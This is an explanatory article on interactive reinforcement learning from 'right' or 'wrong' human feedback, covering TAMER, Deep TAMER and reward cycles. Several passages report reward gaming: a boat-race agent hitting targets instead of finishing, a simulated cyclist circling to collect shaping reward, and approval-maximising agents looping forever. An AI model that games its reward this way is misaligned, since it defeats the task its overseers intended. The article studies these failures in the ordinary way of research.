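# Learning from Right-or-Wrong Human Feedback in Interactive Reinforcement Learning

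## Teaching a learning agent with "right" and "wrong"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher numbers over time. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person gives the agent feedback, advice or examples while it learns. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces this idea to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that one could teach a machine much as one teaches a child, by pointing things out and naming them.

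In the simplest version, a person, called the teacher, watches the agent and presses one button for "right" and another for "wrong". This is called binary feedback because the signal has only two possible values. Each press takes the teacher very little effort. The difficulty is generalisation, which means using feedback from one situation to choose well in situations where the teacher gave none.

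### States, actions and rewards on a small board

Picture a board of four squares by four with a goal in the top right corner. The agent stands on one square and can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. Each square is a state, and the five options are the actions. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; an untrained agent might give all five a probability of 1/5 everywhere. The environment reward is the number that the task itself pays out. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, describe the simplest scheme for such a grid: −1 for each time step and 1 for reaching the goal. (Take the final move to pay just the 1.)

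The agent's score depends on the sum of the rewards still to come. The value of a state is the average of that sum for an agent that starts there and follows a given policy. An agent three moves from the goal on a shortest route will collect −1, −1 and 1, so the value of that state is −1. Four moves away, the value is −2. The value of an action, which textbooks write as Q, is the reward for the action plus the value of the state it leads to. From the square three moves away, a step towards the goal has a Q of −1. A step in the opposite direction has a Q of −3, because it adds two moves to the route, one away and one back.

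The advantage of an action is its Q minus the value of the state, or how much better the action is than what the current policy achieves there on average. It therefore depends on how good the agent already is. Suppose that on this square the agent chooses the good step or the bad one with equal probability, and from everywhere else takes a shortest route that avoids the square. The average is then −2, and the good step has an advantage of +1. Once the agent always takes the good step, the average rises to −1 and the step's advantage drops to 0.

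The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. In *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021), the agent counts the next reward in full, multiplies the second by γ, the third by γ², and so on, then adds up the results. With γ = 0.9, the three-move route is worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 = −1.09. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and the agent is called myopic. On this board, a myopic agent has no basis for choosing a direction unless it is next to the goal, because everywhere else every action earns the same reward of −1.

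The agent has to estimate these values. In Q-learning, a standard method, it keeps a table with one entry for each action in each state. After each action, it shifts the matching entry part of the way towards the reward it received plus γ times the highest entry for the new state.

### Why a person joins in

If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and the table starts at zero, nothing in the table changes until the agent reaches the goal by chance. That first success changes only the entry for the last move. The entry for the move before it changes only when the agent next makes that move. On sixteen squares this is a minor problem, but on a bigger task it can stop learning altogether. Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* with Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross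 lanes of traffic. When the game gave 400 points for reaching the far side, −20 for dying and nothing else, an agent learning alone died for a while and then settled on taking no action, which gave 0. Under a more generous scheme, with 10 points for first reaching certain rows and 100 for getting past a tunnel, the same agent still played poorly for about 3,000 games before it began to improve.

The obvious remedy is to write a better reward, but this is hard. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that eight sets of authors described how they designed rewards for self-driving cars, and all eight had picked a formula and then adjusted it by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. A formula that works in the cases its designer had in mind may fail elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent that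 meets a new type of terrain, where maximising the old reward leads to behaviour nobody intended. Agents can also exploit loopholes in the reward. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe an agent in a boat race that scored best by hitting special targets along the track instead of finishing. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) retells a 1998 example in which a simulated cyclist received extra reward for progress and learned to ride in circles to collect it.

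Some tasks come with no reward. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) uses the example of a robot learning a backflip, in which a person watches each attempt and gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

In all these situations, an observer can often still tell good behaviour from bad. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) points out that the teacher needn't be able to perform the task, only to judge the performance accurately. The judgement doesn't have to be fine-grained either. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa and colleagues, 2018) uses binary feedback because people find it difficult to give exact scores, which require a good understanding of the task, whereas an ordinary observer can judge behaviour as "good" or "bad".

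### Sparse reward and sparse feedback

"Sparse" has two meanings in this field. Environment reward is sparse when the task itself seldom gives a reward, as in the version of Frogger with fewer rewards. Feedback is sparse when the teacher comments on only a small share of the agent's actions. Either can occur without the other. A teacher who comments on every move of a chess game gives dense feedback on a task with a single reward at the end, while a teacher who checks in once an hour on the first grid world gives sparse feedback on a task with a reward at every step.

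Feedback is usually sparse because an agent in a simulator can act far faster, and for far longer, than anyone can watch. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* cites agents that learned complex tasks from roughly 100 to 1,000 human queries over about a million steps, or one answer for every 1,000 to 10,000 steps. People also tire. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that teachers give less feedback over time and tend to stop once the agent has learned the task. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) criticizes most explicit feedback, such as pressing buttons, for demanding attention and interrupting whatever else the person is doing with the robot.

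A lack of feedback from the teacher also differs from a reward of 0 from the task. The task's 0 is a measurement of what the agent's action earned, but a teacher who presses neither button may be content, undecided or absent. A designer who records that silence as a 0 is making an assumption about the teacher that could easily be wrong.

### How much one press conveys

A press is hard to generalise from because it carries little information, comes without a reason, and doesn't show which other states it applies to. Only the amount of information can be calculated.

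Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose the agent has five actions, exactly one of which is correct, and all five are equally likely to be that one. A teacher who names the correct action conveys log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. Now suppose the teacher never errs but only judges an action that the agent picked at random. One time in five the verdict is "right", which identifies the correct action and so also conveys 2.32 bits. Four times in five it is "wrong", which leaves four candidates and conveys only log₂(5/4) = 0.32 bits. The average is 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.72 bits.

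Real teachers make mistakes. Let the label be correct 80% of the time. "Right" then comes up with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and half of those verdicts are errors, because wrong actions are so much more common than right ones. The uncertainty in a two-valued outcome is its entropy,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where p is the probability of one of the two values. For p = 0.32 this gives 0.90 bits. Of that, H(0.2) = 0.72 bits is noise from the teacher's own mistakes. (It matches the earlier 0.72 only because 20% happens to turn up in both places.) What remains is 0.18 bits.

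| What the teacher does in one state | Average information |
|---|---|
| Names the correct action | 2.32 bits |
| Judges a random action, never wrongly | 0.72 bits |
| Judges a random action, correctly 80% of the time | 0.18 bits |

If an action has a 20% chance of being correct, one "right" from a teacher whose feedback is accurate 80% of the time raises that chance to 50%, while one "wrong" lowers it to about 6%.

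*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) reports 33,360 different states for one of its test problems, a Frogger board of six squares by six with four cars. The frog has the same five actions as the agent in the grid world. If the agent tries untested actions one at a time, a perfect teacher needs 2.8 presses per state on average to identify the right one, or about 93,000 presses for the board. At one press a second, nonstop, that takes 26 hours. If the teacher is right only 80% of the time, each press can't convey more than 0.28 bits on average, however cleverly the agent chooses what to try. Identifying one action out of five takes 2.32 bits, so the agent needs more than eight presses per state, or about 280,000 for the board.

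These totals pessimistically assume that the agent starts with no idea which action is right and that it learns each state separately. The first assumption matters because the information in a press depends on how often the agent is already right. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), which concerns training on pass-or-fail outcomes, shows that the entropy of such an outcome peaks at one bit when the learner succeeds half the time and is only about 0.54 bits when it succeeds one time in eight. A press about a half-competent agent can therefore carry more information than a press about a beginner.

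Low bit counts don't rule out successful learning, either. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts with large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from a single reward, often just success or failure, at the end of an attempt that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). By a naive count, that is a tiny fraction of a bit per token, yet the training works. This may be partly because the models, unlike a frog with an empty table, start with a great deal of knowledge, so a few bits only have to select among sensible behaviours.

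### Missing reasons and missing boundaries

Suppose the frog hops forward and the teacher presses "wrong". A car may have been coming from the left, the hop may have been safe but a better gap was about to open, or the teacher may still have been reacting to the previous move. Each explanation calls for a different change in behaviour, but the agent gets the same signal in every case. The signal also doesn't include the correct action. As Najar and Chetouani stress, this kind of feedback is only a response to what the agent did, so the agent has to keep trying alternatives until one earns a "right".

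Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier action a signal was about, and getting it wrong can be worse than having no teacher. Arakawa and colleagues found that delayed feedback could harm existing learning algorithms that treated each signal as immediate.

When the agent stores what it learns in a table, a press about one action in one state changes only one entry, out of 166,800 for the larger Frogger board. If a single car moves by one square, the agent is in a different state, for which the teacher has given no feedback. The usual solution is function approximation, which replaces the table with a fitted function, such as a neural network, that gives similar outputs for similar states. Each press then also affects what the agent learns about similar states. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi credit this effect with much of the human effort saved by systems built on deep neural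 networks.

Similarity between states is hard to define, because two Frogger positions can look almost identical but differ in the one car that matters. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe an experiment by Rosenfeld and colleagues in which participants programmed their own measures of similarity. These sped up learning in a simulated soccer game but made it worse in *Super Mario Bros.* A written rule such as "if a car is one square to the left, wait" contains its own condition, so, as Najar and Chetouani observe, the person who writes it controls how far it generalises. Someone pressing a button has no such control, and the agent must infer the condition from whatever was on the board at the time.

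### Four readings of the same press

Before an agent can generalise from a press, its designer has to decide what kind of evidence a press is. Four readings recur in the research:

- Reward: the press is a number, say +1 or −1, that the agent adds to the environment reward or collects in its place.
- Prediction target: the press is a data point for a model that predicts how the teacher would judge any action in any state.
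- Label on the action: the press is evidence, possibly mistaken, that this action is or isn't the right one in this state.
- Comment on progress: the press rates the action against the agent's current behaviour, as the advantage does.

The choice matters when the teacher stops giving feedback. Suppose the agent in the grid world has learned the shortest route, and the satisfied teacher stops pressing "right". If presses are reward, the correct route now earns less reward than before. A model that predicts approval will keep predicting it from the old presses, unless it is also trained on the silence. If presses are labels, the ones already collected don't change. If presses are comments on progress, silence is expected, because the advantage of the best action has fallen to 0.

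Griffith and colleagues object to turning presses into reward because it is unclear how many points "yes, that's right" should be worth, and earlier researchers had mostly set the number by hand for each new task. Other interpretations of the presses also rest on assumptions that may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments with simulated feedback in which the success of several algorithms depended critically on whether the feedback was of the kind the algorithm assumed. This is harder to guarantee with human teachers, since the meaning of a press can vary with the task, the person, and even the instructions the teacher received.

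## TAMER: predicting the teacher's approval

*TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement; Knox and Stone, 2008) uses each press as a data point to train a model of the teacher. Given a state and an action, the model predicts how much the teacher would approve. At each step, the agent takes the available action with the highest predicted approval. The agent does not learn from the environment reward, so the teacher alone decides what counts as good behaviour. The agent can keep using the model after the teacher has left.

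This turns the problem into supervised learning, which means fitting a function to examples with known answers. The agent doesn't have to trace a reward back through a long history of moves. The agent is also myopic, meaning it ignores an action's later consequences, because the method assumes that the teacher weighed them before giving feedback (the next section examines that assumption).

### One pass through the loop

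The agent describes each possible action by a list of numbers called features. In the simplest version, the model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat{H}(s,a) = \sum_i w_i f_i(s,a)$$

Here H is the teacher's real rule for approving of action a in state s, and Ĥ is the agent's estimate of it. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, give the general loop, which runs once per time step:

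1. The agent reads h, the teacher's signal since the last step: +1 for "right", −1 for "wrong", 0 for no press.
2. If h isn't 0, the agent subtracts its prediction for the last action from h. This is the error. It then adds α × error × fᵢ to each weight, where α is a small fixed step size.
3. If h is 0, the weights stay as they are.
4. The agent predicts the approval for every action in the new state and takes the best.

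Because of step 3, a satisfied teacher can stop pressing without undoing what the agent has learned.

TAMER's first test was Tetris, the game in which pieces made of four blocks fall onto a stack and every completed row disappears. The agent chose where each piece should land, and the features described how each landing would change the board. Suppose there are only two features, the change in the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above) and the change in the height of the tallest column. Both weights start at 0 and α is 0.1. The agent places a piece that adds one hole and raises the tallest column by two rows, and the teacher presses "wrong". The prediction was 0, so the error is −1. The weights become −0.1 for holes and −0.2 for height.

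The next piece can go in two places. One adds a row to the tallest column without making a hole, and the agent predicts −0.2 for it. The other makes a hole without adding height, and the agent predicts −0.1, so it makes the hole. If the teacher originally disliked the hole, the agent has learned the wrong lesson, because the height changed by more than the hole count did. A second "wrong" gives an error of −0.9 and moves the weight for holes to −0.19. This is still slightly above −0.2, so the agent would make the hole again. A third "wrong" moves the weight to −0.271, and the agent would now add the row if the same choice came up.

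That switch is how a TAMER agent explores. Most reinforcement learning agents try some actions at random, but Knox and Stone found that always taking the action with the highest prediction was enough for their tasks, since a good teacher keeps pressing "wrong" until the prediction for the current action falls below that for another. The predictions only have to rank the actions in the teacher's order. They don't have to be accurate, and in the example they never got near −1. But if a teacher is content with a mediocre action because they haven't thought of a better one, nothing pushes the agent to look further. Knox and Stone accept that such cases need some other way of choosing actions.

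### Which action was the press about?

The Tetris agent placed less than one piece a second, so teachers could judge each placement separately. The second test task, Mountain Car, was much faster. A simulated car sits between two steep hills and has to rock back and forth until it has enough momentum to reach the top. The car takes a new action about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone assume that nobody can respond in under 200 milliseconds.

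They solve this by spreading each press over several recent steps. They choose a probability distribution for the teacher's delay, and a step's credit is the probability that the press was about that step. For Mountain Car, they treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a press arrives just as a step ends, the recent steps get the following credit.

| Step, in seconds before the press | Time inside the 0.2–0.6 window | Credit |
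|---|---|---|
| 0.15 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 to 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.45 to 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| 0.60 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The agent multiplies each step's features by its credit, adds the results, and makes one update as if this blend were a single action. Suppose the model has two features, one for pushing left and one for pushing right, and the car pushed left in the two oldest steps and right in the next. The blend is 0.75 left and 0.25 right. With α at 0.2 and both weights starting at 0, a "wrong" sets the weight for left to −0.15 and the weight for right to −0.05.

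That update is good if the teacher was objecting to the pushes to the left, but if the objection was to the push to the right, the agent now prefers the action the teacher disliked. Such mistakes can average out over many presses, but only if the assumed delays are close to the real ones.

### Generalisation comes from the features

A Tetris board of 10 columns by 20 rows has more than 10⁶⁰ possible arrangements, but Knox and Stone's model used only 22 features, including the height of each column, the height differences between neighbouring columns and the number of holes. A press that changes the weight for holes changes the prediction for every placement that makes a hole, on any board. The teacher therefore doesn't have to identify the right action in each state, and a few dozen informative presses can make a large difference because the model has only 22 weights to learn.

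Much of the credit belongs to the people who chose the features. Knox and Stone took these from earlier research on Tetris, so people who understood the game had decided which aspects of it mattered before any teacher gave feedback.

The features also cause the model to apply feedback to boards where it doesn't fit. The model's inputs are only changes to the board, so it treats raising the stack from two rows to four the same as raising it from sixteen to eighteen. A sensible teacher would accept a hole to avoid raising a stack that is already near the top, but might prefer the extra height when the stack is near the bottom. The model gives holes and height the same relative weight in both cases. More feedback can change that weight but can't make it depend on how full the board is.

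A different model can limit how far feedback generalizes. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013), Knox, Stone and Breazeal ran TAMER on Nexi, a wheeled robot that could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay put. The model used two features, the distance and the angle to an object that the teacher could move. To predict approval for an action, the robot averaged the feedback from the most similar situations in which it had taken that action, shrinking each value closer to 0 the less similar the situation was. A "wrong" for turning left therefore did not change the approval it predicted for turning right.

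With those two features and no change to the algorithm, Knox taught the robot five behaviours, such as approaching the object, keeping a conversational distance from it and turning away from it. Active training took between about 5 and 27 minutes per behaviour. Knox was the only teacher. All five behaviours depend only on where the object is, so the features contained everything the robot needed. Training failed when the features stopped matching reality, most often because the object had left the range of the tracking cameras. The teacher was then judging the scene in the room, but the robot linked the feedback to the object's last recorded position. Knox and colleagues added an alarm that went off whenever the cameras lost the object.

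### Fast learning, low ceilings

Nine people trained Tetris agents, five with a background in AI and four with no background in computer science. Each did two practice runs, and Knox and Stone used the third run for the results. By the third game of that run, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that learned without a teacher.

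| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The last two methods search directly for a good policy, without modelling value or approval. They needed hundreds or thousands of games, but then cleared thousands of times as many lines per game as the TAMER agents averaged. TAMER is clearly the better choice if the agent can play only a few games, but clearly not if the number of games is unlimited.

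Most teachers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think the agent could improve. Poor features can't fully explain the agent's limited performance, since some of the far stronger agents used the same kind of linear model. Knox and Stone suspected the constant step size, which keeps the weights changing with every new press. They also suggested that 22 weights may be enough to represent an excellent way of playing but too few to represent how much a person approves of each move.

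In Mountain Car, nineteen people trained agents over three runs of twenty episodes, with the first run as practice. Knox and Stone compared these agents with two that used Sarsa, a standard method that, like Q-learning, estimates the value of each action from environment reward. They tuned one Sarsa agent to perform as well as possible over the first 3 episodes and the other over 20. The TAMER agents outperformed the 3-episode Sarsa agent throughout. They outperformed the 20-episode agent for the first five episodes and performed about as well as it did after that. Agents trained by the five best teachers outperformed both Sarsa agents, while those trained by the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-episode agent.

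If anything, this comparison favors Sarsa, because its learning curve leaves out the fifty or more rounds of search used to choose its settings. The four teachers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

### Deep TAMER: learning from the screen

For many tasks, nobody has a ready list of useful features. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) gave an agent only the screen of the Atari game Bowling. Each state consisted of the two latest images, or 51,200 numbers. Fitting a large neural network to that many inputs normally takes far more data than a person can supply by pressing a button.

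So they obtained the features before any teaching began. They let an agent play at random, collected the screen images, and trained an autoencoder on them. An autoencoder has one network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers (here 100) and another that tries to rebuild the image from that list. After training, they kept the compressing network and froze it. They then needed the teacher's presses only to train a small second network, with fewer than 2,000 adjustable numbers, to predict the approval for each of the game's four actions from the 100 features.

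Features that are good for redrawing the screen may not be good for judging a throw. A ball that covers a few pixels adds little to the reconstruction error, so the compression could easily lose its position. Evidently the features kept enough information in Bowling, where random play also produces most of the scenes that skilled play does. In a game with later levels that a random player never reaches, the autoencoder would have had no examples of those levels to learn from.

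Deep TAMER also reuses feedback. The original method learns from each press once, while Deep TAMER stores every press with the steps it might refer to and keeps learning from the stored presses between new ones. A 15-minute session typically produced around 1,000 presses.

The two methods also handle credit differently. TAMER compares the press with the blended prediction for the whole window. If two steps share the credit equally and their predictions are +1 and −3, the blend is −1, so a "wrong" press (−1) produces no error and no change. Deep TAMER compares the press with each step separately and pulls both predictions towards −1.

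Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and then trained a new agent for 15. On average, the agents passed their teachers' scores after 7 minutes and the score of a professional game tester after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up better than their teachers, and the other three at least matched theirs. Two leading deep reinforcement learning methods learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes. Even after days of training, methods of that kind had scored only 35 to 70 out of a possible 270.

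The original TAMER, with nine teachers and the same screens, failed to learn the game. Warnell and colleagues plausibly attribute this to its linear model, but Deep TAMER also differs in its features, the error it minimizes and its number of updates, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences. The experiment also covered only one game.

Deep TAMER spread the credit for each press over the frames from 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier, about 76 frames at 20 frames a second. A distribution that put most of the credit within the first second did worse, probably because teachers waited to see how many pins fell. The right window therefore depends on the task, and someone has to set it. Teachers waiting for the result is also a problem for the reasoning behind TAMER, in which the teacher judges an action by foreseeing where it leads.

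### A baseline and an ancestor

*Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) introduces TAMER as an early example of learning from evaluations, and Bahrpeyma classifies both TAMER and Deep TAMER as methods that replace the task's reward. Deep TAMER has served as a baseline for longer than TAMER. *CREW* (2024) extended it to continuous actions, such as steering by any angle, by adding a second network that learns to output the action the first predicts the teacher would like most.

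In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) tested that version against their own system, GUIDE, with 50 people who had no training in the tasks. Teachers using GUIDE rated the agent continuously by hovering a mouse over a scale. The two systems did about equally well in a bowling game, but GUIDE's success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher in a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek, both played in mazes. GUIDE's agents also received environment reward and took future reward into account, and their teachers gave richer feedback, so the gap doesn't show that predicting approval was the problem. GUIDE kept TAMER's central idea, since it fitted a model to the ratings and let the model take over when the person left.

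The ratings turned out to be a poor target. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reanalysed the data from those 50 people and found that the same person often gave very different ratings to nearly identical behaviour at different times in a session. Knox and Stone had expected this kind of inconsistency in 2008, since teachers raise their standards as the agent improves, but fatigue or wandering attention would produce similar inconsistency. Whatever the cause, a model fitted to all the ratings at once has to average contradictory ones. Ji and Chen instead compared ratings given within the same five seconds and trained on which of two moments the person had rated higher. With the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, this beat GUIDE's original model on all three games. With all 50, it did slightly worse on the treasure hunt until Ji and Chen combined the models fitted to different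 people by voting.

Another weakness is that the agent's exploration depends on the teacher pressing "wrong". Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, had 14 people judge recordings of a robot moving a soft toy. They gave 1.71 positive presses for every negative one when the robot had a plain face, and 2.65 when it had a cute one. The gap between the faces could be chance (p = 0.061), but people favoured "right" in both cases, even though half the recordings were failures. Eggers and colleagues then wrote a version of TAMER that randomly changes some "right" presses to "wrong" when the teacher seems too generous. It helped in a small grid world, over three trials. But it detects generosity by comparing the presses with environment reward, and a designer with a reward good enough for that has much less need of TAMER.

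Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had people share a virtual space with a moving robot. Feedback that people volunteered matched their sense of safety better than feedback they gave when prompted. If choosing to give feedback carries information, choosing not to might as well, but TAMER discards every moment when the teacher gives no feedback.

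Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used brain activity instead of button presses as feedback. They recorded 21 people watching or steering a simulated robot arm, and trained a classifier to tell from the signal whether the robot's action was a good one. The decoded signal sped up learning when it was used to adjust the agent's estimates of how valuable its actions were, but made little or no difference when it was used to adjust the reward.

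## What happens when approval is treated as reward

A TAMER agent considers only the approval it predicts for its next action. A more obvious design is to use the teacher's button presses as reward in an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, so that the agent tries to maximize approval over time. The agent can use the presses instead of the environment reward, or add the two together, which is called reward shaping. Both versions can fail badly even if the teacher never presses the wrong button and the agent learns perfectly.

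### Cobot and the virtual kitchen

One early system was Cobot, a software agent in the text-based online community LambdaMOO. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, in *Cobot* (2001), let users reward or punish what it did. Over five months, 254 users sent 3,171 signals, and Cobot learned nontrivial preferences for a number of them, though an average of about 12 signals per user isn't much to learn a person's tastes from. Citing Cobot, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues write in *Social is special* (2017) that machines trained with human rewards and punishments often unlearn their early training or pick up behaviour that their teachers neither intended nor noticed.

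Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested the assumption behind these systems that a person's signals work like ordinary reward. They used Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which people teach a simulated robot to cook. Players tried to steer the robot's exploration as well as judge its actions, and they used praise and punishment in different ways. Steering is a problem for a standard algorithm, which would apply a reward meant to encourage the next action to the previous one. The MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page recommends that an agent show what it is about to do, for example by looking at the object it plans to use.

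People praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, cite Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 kitchen study, in which 16 of 18 teachers gave more praise than punishment during the first quarter of the session, when agents generally perform worst. Over all sessions, 69.8% of the signals were positive. Knox and Stone also checked their own records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in Tetris or Mountain Car. Forty-five had given more praise than punishment, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents cleared fewer than ten lines a game, yet their teachers had still given more praise than punishment.

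### A loop worth more than the goal

Suppose an agent stands one step from the goal. Entering the goal earns a "right", worth 1, and ends the task. Stepping back earns nothing, but returning from there earns another "right", since the agent is again moving towards the goal. An agent that steps back and forth forever collects 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. With discount factor γ, the total is

$$\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

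The value of the loop exceeds 1, the value of entering the goal, when γ² + γ > 1, which is true when γ is above about 0.618. An agent that maximises approval will then never enter the goal. A loop like this, which collects net approval each time round, is called a positive reward cycle.

One remedy is for the trainer to press "wrong", worth −1, whenever the agent steps back. The discounted total for looping is then −1 + γ − γ² + γ³ − …, which equals −1/(1 + γ) and is always negative.

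| Discount factor | Entering the goal | Looping, no penalty | Looping, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.37 | −0.59 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.74 | −0.53 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 49.75 | −0.50 |

A weaker penalty may not be enough, because it has to exceed γ² + γ − 1, which is 0.71 when γ is 0.9 and 0.97 when γ is 0.99. When γ is close to 1, the teacher therefore has to punish the step back almost as strongly as they praise the step forward. The teacher could instead reward the final step more, but this takes about 50 presses of "right" when γ is 0.99, and no finite number is enough when γ is 1.

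Even strict punishment works here only because the loop has one wrong step for each right one, and other loops have more right steps than wrong ones. If an agent takes a forbidden shortcut back to the start of a route, a teacher might punish two steps through the shortcut and praise four steps along the rest of the loop. With praise worth 1 and punishment worth −1, the agent gains 2 on each lap, even though the teacher judged every action fairly.

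These sums may explain why the early systems discounted future reward so heavily. When programmers write the reward, they rarely set the discount factor below 0.9. Knox and Stone found that every earlier project using human reward had discounted the future more heavily than this. Cobot used 0.7 and the kitchen 0.75. One system used 0.99, but it took a step every 5 milliseconds, so reward one second away counted for about 13% of its full value. Nobody had pointed out this pattern before. Researchers may have found by trial and error that short-sighted agents were easier to teach.

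### When extra reward is safe

Ng, Harada and Russell worked out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a move from s to s′, the agent then receives an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

An agent moving through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on first receives an extra reward of γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). Its second extra reward, after discounting, is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at every later step, so the total after n steps is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the route ends in a state with a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀). A route that goes on forever has the same total, provided γ is below 1, because γⁿ shrinks towards 0. All routes from a given state therefore gain or lose the same amount,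 and the best one remains the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of extra reward guarantees this for every task.

In the example, suppose the square next to the goal has a potential of 1, the square behind it and the goal both have a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9. Stepping back now gives an extra reward of −1, and returning gives 0.9. Looping forever gives a discounted total of −1. Entering the goal also gives −1, so the extra reward favours neither choice, and a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal makes entering it the better one.

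Human feedback breaks this condition because people don't penalize a step back by the same amount they rewarded the step forward. The condition also requires the extra reward to depend only on the states before and after the step, but a teacher's feedback can change with fatigue, mood and how well the agent has done recently.

If the teacher's presses are the only reward, however, they have to break the condition. Otherwise, every route from a given square would earn the same total and the agent would have no reason to prefer any of them. The presses also have to make the intended route the most rewarding one, which isn't guaranteed even if each press is sensible on its own.

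### Thirty squares and five discount factors

Knox and Stone first looked for the problem in old data. They took 19 models of approval that teachers had trained in Mountain Car with TAMER, and used each model's predictions as the reward for a new agent that could take future reward into account. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 agents got the worst possible score, never reaching the top of the hill in the 400 steps allowed. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of them got that score. As the discount factor rose, the agents collected more predicted approval but performed worse at the task. The five agents they watched at a discount factor of 1 were each moving in a repeating loop.

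But the teachers in that data had been training myopic agents, and might have given different feedback to far-sighted ones. So Knox and Stone ran a live experiment on a grid of 30 squares. Teachers recruited online had to train a simulated robot frog to find water as fast as possible. The shortest route took 19 moves. Training ended after the frog reached the water five times or took 300 steps.

An algorithm called VI-TAMER controlled the frog. It fits a TAMER model to the presses, treats the predicted approval as reward, and plans ahead using a map of where each move leads. It recalculated the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per step, so it was never more than a few steps behind the best policy for the current model. Any failure was therefore probably due to the goal of maximising approval rather than to poor learning.

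After exclusions, 42 teachers remained, spread over discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. Success fell as the discount factor rose. The frog was significantly less likely to reach the water all five times at a discount factor of 0.9 (p = 0.03) or 1 (p = 0.0006) than at 0 (the myopic frog), but the difference at 0.7 was not significant.

At each discount factor, the frogs that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any that did. Frogs with higher discount factors, which are more far-sighted, failed at lower ratios. Some teachers adapted their feedback. Everyone who taught a myopic frog gave more praise than punishment, while most of those with frogs at 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment. One teacher at 0.9 remarked that the frog barely responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked.

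Adapting did not always prevent positive reward cycles. Knox and Stone found at least one such cycle in 35 of the 42 final models of approval (83%), and in half of the models from teachers who had mostly punished.

Knox and Stone reject the idea of making every reward negative to get the agent to finish quickly, because it assumes that every way of finishing is a good one. A self-driving car that loses a point for every second on the road could stop the losses soonest by crashing.

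### Making the task go on

Knox and Stone's own remedy was to stop treating the goal as the end of the task. When the agent reaches the goal, the algorithm records a move back to the start, so the agent counts the approval it can earn on the next run as part of the value of reaching the goal. They call this a continuing task rather than an episodic one.

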